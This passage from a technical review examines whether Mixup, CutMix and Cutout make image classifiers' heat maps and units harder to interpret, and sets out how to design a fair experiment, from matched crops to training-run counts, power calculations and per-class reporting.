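Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, reached a different conclusion about Mixup. In their model of the data, most images show two features of their class and a few show only one. They prove that removing part of an image, as Cutout does, makes the network learn both features. Mixing images, as Mixup does, only strengthens the network's response to features it would have learned anyway. CutMix removes part of an image and mixes in part of another, so it has both effects.

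| Theory | Features of the class in each image | Plain training learns | Augmented training learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Yun | One | Common features | Cutout: common and rare; CutMix: all |
| Zou and colleagues | One | Common features | Mixup: common and rare |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Two | One per class, with few exceptions | Midpoint Mixup: both |
| Li and colleagues | Usually two | One per class | Cutout and CutMix: both; Mixup: one, more strongly |

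The disagreement partly reflects how heavily the images are mixed. Li and colleagues assume that the original image's features stay clearly stronger than those of the image mixed into it. This means the original must make up roughly more than 70% of the blend, which rules out midpoint Mixup. Their result therefore applies better to the light blending that Mixup's inventors recommended for ImageNet than to the heavy blending used to train the network that Won and colleagues tested.

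Li and colleagues also count random cropping as a way of removing features. The theorems compare each augmentation with no augmentation, but the baseline in the interpretability studies already uses random crops. If cropping is enough to make a network learn several features, Cutout may add little. On CIFAR-100, cropping alone raised the accuracy of a VGG-16 network from 63.7% to 69.3%, compared with 66.9% for Cutout and 67.4% for Mixup.

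In theory, Mixup can also make a model learn less. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, studied linear models of images with two useful features. One feature, like a fixed background, hardly varies. The other, like the object itself, varies more but separates the classes better. They prove that plain training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produces a model with at least half of its squared weight on the object. With Mixup or label smoothing, the weight on the object shrinks towards zero as the background becomes more constant.

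This happens because a soft label sets a target that the network can overshoot. Suppose the target is a log-odds of 3, or a probability of about 95%. The background always has a strength of 1, while the object's strength is 2 in some pictures and 6 in others. A weight of 3 on the background produces the target log-odds in every picture. Any weight on the object alone gives some pictures three times the log-odds of others, so they can't all match the target. With one-hot labels, higher log-odds are always better, and the object raises them more than the background does for the same weight.

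Chidambaram and Ge found the same problem in image classifiers trained on pictures whose backgrounds matched their classes. Classifiers trained with Mixup or label smoothing failed to generalise across the usual range of settings, while those given plain training with weight decay succeeded. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment with attached pictures, where Mixup helped. But the misleading picture in that experiment varied in strength, whereas a fixed background doesn't. So whether Mixup makes a network use more of an object may depend on how steady the other clues in the pictures are.

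### From learned features to heat maps

If a network uses a dog's tail as well as its face, the heat map should cover more of the dog, and a box drawn around the map would fit the dog better. But this alone wouldn't lower EnergyPG, the share of the attribution inside the annotators' box, because that box contains both the face and the tail.

EnergyPG could still fall if the extra features are near the edge of the object. Suppose a blurry map of the face has 95% of its attribution inside the box, while a map of the tail has only 60%. EnergyPG is then 0.95 for a network that relies only on the face and 0.775 for one that relies equally on the face and the tail. EnergyPG would also fall if the extra features were part of the surroundings, as in the theory about fixed backgrounds.

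This link between features and heat maps is an inference, since none of the theorems covers attribution. It fits Won and colleagues' finding that attribution was higher both on the object and around it in the augmented networks. A network that has learned several features can still work when one is hidden, so the theory of Li and colleagues also fits Yun and colleagues' tests with blanked-out areas, where Mixup helped much less than Cutout and CutMix.

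Other results fit the theory less well. CutMix's advantage in drawing boxes around objects disappeared in the fairer re-test, but some of that advantage should have remained if the network used more of the object. Mixup didn't improve the boxes on ImageNet even in the original test.

Oh and Yun's theory can explain why CutMix's heat maps extend onto the background only if similar backgrounds recur across photographs, in which case they act more like features than noise. Their result that every patch contributes equally would give a patch of background as much attribution as a patch of the object, but it applies to training images, whose noise the network has memorised. The published maps come from images the network had not seen. In the theory, new noise in these images would contribute almost nothing, so the maps would highlight the feature.

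### Measurements on real networks

Oh and Yun looked for signs of rare features in ResNet-18 networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. They used a published score of how typical each image is of its class, and assumed that atypical images have rarer features. The misclassified images averaged 0.687 with ordinary crops and flips, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. The order matches the theory, but the differences are small, and a more accurate network tends to fail on harder images whatever features it has learned.

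In *FMix*, Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) compared what networks learn from Mixup and CutMix images. They trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it, and estimated how much information the codes contained about the original CIFAR-10 test images. The estimate was 78.1 for a network trained on ordinary images, 70.4 with Mixup and 83.2 with CutMix. They concluded that Mixup distorts what a network learns in a way that CutMix does not. This may not apply to classifiers, which can ignore most of an image, because an autoencoder has to reproduce all of it.

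To check whether the difference carried over to classifiers, Harris and colleagues trained five networks with each method. They then added up the values in each GradCAM heat map and averaged the totals over the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training method | Average total of the heat map | Variation between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 146 | 5 |
| Mixup | 162 | 3 |
| CutMix | 131 | 6 |

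They interpret Mixup's higher total as a sign that the network uses more of its features in its decisions. The total can't distinguish a wider map from a brighter one, or show whether the map falls on the object. Mixup's result is consistent with using more features, but CutMix's low total is the opposite of what the theory about CutMix would suggest. It also fits poorly with the wider CutMix maps that Won and colleagues describe, although their main tests used a different network and larger images.

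In *Understanding the Benefits of Image Augmentations*, Iceland and Kanan (2023) used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure which layers augmentation changes. CKA compares how two networks represent the same images and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. For each architecture, they trained two networks without augmentation and one with each augmentation. For example, if the two unaugmented networks had a similarity of 0.80 and the augmented network's average similarity to them was 0.72, they recorded a drop of 10%. The table gives the average drop over all convolutional layers.

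| Augmentation | ResNet-32 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | ResNet-50, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | −1.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Brightness changes | 6.4% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Mixup | 7.3% | 3.3% | 16.9% | −0.1% |
| CutMix | 4.9% | 15.6% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

Iceland and Kanan conclude that augmentations that combine two images change a network considerably more than those that alter a single image. This is reasonably clear for CutMix but not for Mixup. Mixup's largest drop comes from a ResNet-18 that was only 49.8% accurate, while every other version of that network scored at least 70%, so its training may have gone wrong. Without ResNet-18, Mixup's average drop is 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for brightness changes.

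They also found that the deeper layers usually changed most in the two networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on smaller images. The early layers had probably already learned general features such as edges. In the two networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, both early and deep layers changed. The networks in the main interpretability study were also trained from scratch, so there is little reason to expect changes only in their last layers.

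A large drop in similarity can be hard to see in a plot of a network's responses. In one layer of ResNet-56, similarity fell by 21.2% with CutMix and 2.0% with Cutout. Yet when Iceland and Kanan plotted that layer's response to a picture of a hen, the CutMix network looked no more different from the unaugmented networks than the Cutout network did. Both augmented networks responded more strongly to the hen's wattle than to the rest of its body, which gives little sign that they used more of the bird.

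### Several features in one neuron

A network can learn more features without having more units that people can interpret. Oh and Yun's main theorems use one neuron per class, so a single dog neuron has to respond to every dog feature the network learns. After plain training, it responds mainly to common features such as faces. After CutMix, it responds to faces, tails and rarer features, along with the memorised noise, so it no longer represents one thing.

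If augmentation makes units respond to more than one thing, Network Dissection could find fewer concepts. It measures the overlap (intersection over union) between the area where a unit is most active and the area a concept covers. Suppose a concept covers 15% of all pixels and a unit's top 1% of activations all fall on it. The overlap is 0.01/0.15, or about 0.067, which is above the cut-off of 0.04. If only half of those activations fall on the concept because the unit also responds to something else, the overlap drops to 0.005/0.155, or about 0.032, and the unit no longer counts as a detector even though the network still uses the concept.

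In a network with more neurons, each feature could have its own neuron. Oh and Yun saw the same pattern of learning in simulations with ten neurons per class, but they measured the neurons' combined response to each feature. The theorems for larger networks also don't specify how the features are divided among the neurons, so they are compatible with a rise or a fall in the number of concept detectors. CKA can't settle this either, because it stays the same when the activations are rotated, and a rotation can turn a layer with one feature per unit into one where every unit mixes several.

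## How to set up a fair comparison

Proofs about artificial images can suggest what Mixup or CutMix does to a network, but only experiments on real networks can show whether it makes them harder to interpret. In a fair experiment, the networks differ systematically only in augmentation, and a gap in their scores counts as an effect only if it is larger than the gap between two networks with identical training. Researchers must make several choices before training starts.

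### Decide what to measure

The first step is to write down which meaning of "interpretable" the experiment will test and pick one main score for it. For agreement with people, this could be EnergyPG. For faithfulness, it could be a deletion test scored on log-odds, which depends less on the network's confidence. For the network's units, it could be how well people predict what activates them. None of these scores is perfect, but choosing one in advance stops researchers from picking whichever result looks best.

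The number of possible comparisons grows quickly. *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, the journal version of Won and colleagues' study, compared five networks trained with augmentation against a baseline on ImageNet, using three scores and five attribution methods, for a total of 75 comparisons. If the augmentations had no effect, about four of these would still look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

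The attribution methods need a check too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it can't learn what distinguishes a handwritten 0 from other digits. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. A researcher comparing augmentations could train one extra network on shuffled labels and score its maps too. If its EnergyPG is about as high as the baseline's, the score mostly reflects what is in the picture, and that attribution method shouldn't count towards the main result.

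### Change one thing at a time

Split labels seem to lower interpretability scores more than mixed images do, so an experiment should vary the two separately. Each method then needs four kinds of training, one for each combination of mixed or unmixed images and split or unsplit labels.

| Training | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary | One-hot |
| Mixed images only | Mixed | One-hot, for the class with the larger share |
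| Split labels only | Ordinary, from the class with the larger share | Split |
| Full method | Mixed | Split |

All networks trained with any kind of mixing should use the same sequence of mixing ratios and the same pairs of images, because otherwise one could happen to get heavier mixing than another. Won and colleagues trained all four kinds of network for Mixup but not for CutMix.

Researchers should also state how they set the label, because "CutMix" doesn't always mean the same thing. *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps* (Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera, 2025) tests a version in which the mixed image keeps the full label of the picture that received the patch. Ordinary CutMix mixes the labels of the two pictures, so the results may not apply to it.

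Cutout makes a useful fifth group if it blanks out the same rectangles that CutMix fills. If no rectangle covers more than half the image, Cutout and the images-only form of CutMix both keep the original one-hot label. The two groups then differ only in whether the rectangle is blank or shows part of another image.

### Use the same crops

The baseline already uses random crops and flips, so these must be the same for every network. Using the same settings isn't enough if the networks are trained in different libraries. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) showed that TensorFlow's standard random crop picks small crops more often than PyTorch's crop of the same name. PyTorch makes every crop area equally likely, while TensorFlow makes every crop height equally likely, which gives an area $A$ a probability density proportional to $1/\sqrt{A}$.

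If the smallest allowed crop covers 5% of the image, about 36% of TensorFlow's crops cover less than a quarter of the image, compared with 21% of PyTorch's, ignoring the limits on the crop's shape. In Chou's tests on small vision transformers trained for 30 epochs, TensorFlow's cropping lowered ImageNet accuracy from 67.35% to 65.55%. A small crop can cut off a dog's tail much as Cutout can hide it, so a difference in crops could easily be mistaken for an effect of the augmentation.

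The best crop range also depends on how long training lasts. Chou tried minimum crop areas from 2.5% to 25% with PyTorch's crop, and found that 25% gave the best accuracy after 30 epochs and 2.5% after 300. A range that suits the baseline may therefore be too harsh for a network that also trains on mixed images. It makes sense to use one range for the main experiment and then repeat the comparison with another.

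### Match the training

Every network should be trained with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of updates. Training length can change the heat maps as well as the accuracy. Chou found that longer training concentrated the attribution in fewer places. This held for every crop range and for gradient maps, GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. If those places lie on the object, longer training could raise EnergyPG even if the augmentation had no effect. Chou tested only vision transformers, so the effect may differ in ResNet-50.

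Networks trained for the same number of epochs can still get different amounts of training. Dorneles and colleagues trained every network for 30 epochs, but they added an altered copy of each image to the augmented training sets, which doubled them from 45,000 images to 90,000. With 32 images per batch, the networks trained on augmented data got about 84,000 updates and the baseline about 42,000. Some of the differences between their maps could come from the extra training.

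Researchers should also train the baseline themselves. The released ImageNet baseline in Won and colleagues' study reached 76.32% accuracy. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 five times with the same published recipe. Their baselines averaged 76.89% with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, which puts the released baseline about four standard deviations below their average. The released CutMix network, at 78.60%, is close to their CutMix average of 78.52%. CutMix therefore gains 2.3 points with the released networks but only 1.6 with the retrained ones. This discrepancy could come from a difference in software or in which epoch each team saved. Training all the networks in one program would remove both possibilities.

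For each round of training, a researcher can draw new starting weights and a new image order and use them for one network of each kind, so that no method gets a luckier start within a round. Dorneles and colleagues gave all their networks the same starting weights, which was fair to each augmentation. But they used only one set, and another might have given different results.

### Compare at matched accuracy as well

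More accurate networks tend to have units that are harder to interpret, so CutMix's higher accuracy could by itself lower its interpretability score. Reporting the scores twice can help detect this, first with each network at its best accuracy and then with all networks at the same accuracy.

The simplest way to match accuracy is to save copies of each network during training. Researchers could then compare a baseline that finishes at 76.9% with an earlier copy of the CutMix network that also scores 76.9%. They should choose the copies using images outside the final test set, to avoid favouring copies that scored well by chance. Dorneles and colleagues set aside 5,000 images for this.

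The earlier CutMix copy has had less training, which may itself change the maps. Another option is to train the CutMix network for the full time on fewer photographs, but this limits what it can learn. If the gap in interpretability appears at both best accuracy and matched accuracy, accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap. If the gap disappears at matched accuracy, the cause may be CutMix's higher accuracy rather than the mixing, although users of CutMix would still get a less interpretable network.

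### Count training runs, not just images

On ImageNet, the baseline's Inter-Model Deletion score is 52.13 and Mixup's is 49.76, each with a standard error of 0.18. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gap of 2.4 points is more than nine times its standard error. This is why Won and colleagues get such small p-values.

But these errors cover only the variation between images, not between training runs. Suppose the scores of networks with identical training have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (This figure is an assumption, since Won and colleagues did not measure it.) The standard error of the difference is then

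$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 2.1 .$$

The gap is now only 1.1 times its error, and chance could easily produce it.

Even the standard errors over images may be too small. The baseline's standard error is between 0.33 and 0.42 for each attribution method, but only 0.18 for the average of all five. A reduction this large would be expected if the five methods gave independent results. But if an image that scores badly with one method tends to score badly with the others, the true standard error of the average is larger. It is safer to average the five scores for each image first and calculate the standard error from those averages.

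The number of runs to plan for depends on the size of the gap, $\delta$, and the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With a 5% significance test, the number of runs per method is approximately

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 .$$

For Mixup's gap of 2.4 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives $15.7 \times 0.39 = 6.1$, or seven runs per method after rounding up. The formula treats the standard deviation as known. Because it has to be estimated, seven runs give slightly less than 80% power, so eight would be safer.

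The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the standard deviation were 3 points, each method would need 25 runs. Without Guided Backpropagation, Mixup's gap shrinks to 1.1 points, and detecting it would take about 30 runs even with a standard deviation of 1.5. Detecting CutMix's gap of 6 points would take only three.

A researcher could first train five baselines to estimate the standard deviation, but the estimate would be rough. If it were 1.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3. Seven runs of each of the four kinds of training would mean training 28 ImageNet networks for 300 epochs each. Starting with CIFAR-10 would take less compute, and Mixup's gap there is about 15 points, so a few runs should be enough unless the scores vary enormously.

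### How much retraining changes a heat map

Evidence on this is mixed. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained the same networks repeatedly on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only the random seed, the order of the images or the amount of dropout. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given explanation. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the two networks' explanations is

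$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5| .$$

Consistency is 100% if the classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. For small convolutional networks that differed only in their seeds, the classifier was right more than 97% of the time, so consistency was about 5%, even though the accuracy of such networks on the digits varied by only about 0.04 points. Consistency averaged about 33% across the neural networks in the study.

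*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports much more stable maps. For each architecture, ten networks with different seeds produced similar GradCAM maps. Their LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of changing parts of an image.

The two studies used different networks and images, and they measured different things. Suppose one network's maps are always slightly brighter in the top left corner. A classifier could learn to recognise them almost every time, even though the brighter corner would hardly affect their correlation with another network's maps. High correlation and low consistency can therefore occur together.

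An average score may also vary less than the individual maps do. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that maps can change between seeds, but the correlations between maps that it uses as summary measures stayed fairly stable when the researchers retrained ResNet-50 and another convolutional network. Measuring the variation in EnergyPG or a deletion score requires retraining the networks in the experiment and calculating that score each time, because it can't be worked out from these studies.

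### A case study with one baseline

Dorneles and colleagues designed a careful comparison but left out one control. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with seven augmentations: CutMix, random crops, colour changes, blur, elastic distortion, histogram equalisation and affine changes such as rotation. They trained three networks per augmentation, each with a different random seed, which is an improvement on testing a single network. For every test image, they correlated each network's GradCAM map with the baseline's and averaged the three results. The median correlation was below 0.5 for all seven augmentations.

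The results for all seven augmentations were much alike, even though blur, colour changes and CutMix alter an image in very different ways. Most of the apparent change in what the network uses could therefore come from something the augmentations had in common, such as the extra updates or the randomness of training. The study had only one baseline, so there is no way to tell from it how much two baselines' maps would differ.

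The same measurements would be much more informative with several baselines. Suppose the CutMix maps have a median correlation of 0.45 with the baselines' maps. If the baselines' maps have a median correlation of 0.48 with one another, CutMix has changed the maps little more than retraining does, but if that figure is 0.85, CutMix has changed them a great deal. Seven baselines would give 21 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each network appears in six of them. To estimate the error, a researcher should resample whole networks instead of pairs.

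Comparing the three CutMix networks would have given a partial answer without further training. But it would probably have understated the effect of retraining, because those networks started from the same weights and were trained on images in the same order.

A second result has a similar problem. Dorneles and colleagues compared the brightest parts of the maps and found less overlap between the top 5% of pixels than between the top 20%. They took this as confirmation that the augmented networks focus on different details. But the overlap would fall even for unrelated maps. If each map marks a random share $q$ of the pixels, the expected intersection over union is about

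$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q},$$

which is 0.11 for the top 20% and 0.03 for the top 5%. The overlap between two baselines would again give a fair point of comparison.

### Choose the images first

The journal version's localization test used 2,000 ImageNet images, again only those that were correctly classified with a score above 0.6 and had a box covering 10% to 50% of the picture. The upper limit is reasonable because almost any map scores well when the box fills the image. But together these rules favour clear pictures of medium-sized objects and leave out small objects, for which the background may matter most.

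The confidence rule is a particular problem for Mixup because split labels make a network less confident. In experiments by Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-100, depending on the network, Mixup lowered average confidence by 0.17 to 0.20 in the classes where accuracy improved and by 0.19 to 0.24 in the classes where it got worse. An image that scores 0.75 with the baseline would therefore typically score about 0.55 with Mixup and fail the confidence rule.

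If researchers apply the rule to each network separately, the Mixup network gets easier images than the baseline does. If they keep only the images that pass for every network, they test every network on the same images but leave out many that the Mixup network handles worst. Either way, the rule could hide some of the harm that Mixup does.

It is better to draw a random sample of images before running any of the networks. The main result should cover the whole sample, with a second result for the images that all the networks classify correctly, whatever their confidence. To compare easy and hard images, researchers can grade difficulty with a network that isn't part of the experiment. They can also keep objects of every size and report EnergyPG separately for small, medium and large boxes, alongside the score a uniform map would get.

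If the comparison includes misclassified images, researchers have to choose which class each map explains. Dorneles and colleagues used the class that each network predicted. If the baseline predicts "dog" and the CutMix network predicts "cat", their maps explain different classes and may differ for that reason alone. The researchers checked whether this affected their results and found little effect. The true class is the natural choice for EnergyPG, because the box belongs to that object, while the predicted class makes more sense for a faithfulness test, because users want that decision explained.

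### Report results by class

An augmentation can help with some classes and hurt others. On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues measured each class's recall, the share of its images that the network gets right. With Mixup, a ResNet's recall rose by 7.3 points for beetles but fell by 6.7 for dolphins. On ImageNet, Mixup and CutMix both improved average accuracy, but recall fell in 332 of the 1,000 classes with Mixup and in 225 with CutMix. The average fall in those classes was about 2 points, or one of the 50 validation images in each class, so some of the falls may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging five training runs.

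Heat maps could change in the same uneven way, and an average over all classes would hide the differences between them. But a random sample of 2,000 ImageNet images has only about two per class. Judging by the errors that Won and colleagues report, even 50 images per class would give GradCAM's EnergyPG a standard error of about 0.025 in each class, which is larger than the average gap of 0.019 between Mixup and the baseline.

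A more practical approach is to divide the classes into those where recall rose and those where it fell, and report the interpretability score for each group. Researchers should use one set of images to form the groups and another to calculate the scores. Otherwise, a few unusual images could affect both the grouping and the scores.

### Stability as an optional measure

Slightly brightening a photograph should barely change its heat map, and rotating the photograph should rotate the map with it. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, tested this with changes in brightness, hue, saturation, rotation, size and position. They correlated the maps from before and after each change, correcting for any movement of the image. They then divided the average correlation by a similar average for the network's probability. A score below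 1 means the map is less stable than the prediction.

For a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 0.48 for stability under brightness changes and 0.21 under rotation. Guided Backpropagation scored 1.01 and 0.82, but it did poorly in a faithfulness test that covered the most important pixels. It may be stable largely because it reproduces the picture. High stability is no use without faithfulness, so stability should be a secondary measure.

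Training with a wider range of ordinary augmentations barely changed stability. Neither set of augmentations included Mixup or CutMix, so their effect on stability is still unknown.

A comparison involving Mixup should report the map correlation separately, because the stability score also depends on the network's confidence. Tětková and Hansen shift the probability curve up so that it starts at 1, then divide the average map correlation by the average shifted probability. Suppose two networks have an average map correlation of 0.35, and rotation halves both of their probabilities on average. If one starts at 0.9, its shifted average is 0.55 and its stability score is $0.35/0.55 = 0.64$. If the other starts at 0.6, its shifted average is 0.70 and its score is 0.50. The less confident network appears to have less stable maps, although the average correlations are identical.

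### Checklist and results table

Before training:

- Name the meaning of interpretability, the main score and the attribution methods.
- Test the attribution methods on a network trained with shuffled labels.
- Plan separate groups for mixed images, split labels and both together.
- Fix the crop program, crop range, optimizer, schedule and number of updates.
- Estimate the variation between baselines and calculate how many runs to train.
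- Draw the test images at random.

After training:

- Score every run at its best accuracy and at a matched accuracy.
- Repeat any deletion test with the networks' confidence matched.
- Calculate errors over training runs as well as over images.
- Compare baselines with one another before comparing them with augmented networks.
- Give results for each attribution method and each group of classes.

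The table shows a layout for one augmentation. "SD" is the standard deviation between training runs, and "gap" is the difference from the baseline, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Result | Baseline | Mixed images only | Split labels only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Number | Number | Number | Number |
| Best accuracy | Mean, SD | Mean, SD | Mean, SD | Mean, SD |
| Main score at best accuracy | Mean, SD | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap |
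| Main score at matched accuracy | Mean, SD | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap |
| Main score for each attribution method | Mean, SD | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap |
| Main score where recall rose | Mean, SD | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap |
| Main score where recall fell | Mean, SD | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap | Mean, SD, gap |
| Map correlation with the baselines | Between baselines | Median, gap | Median, gap | Median, gap |
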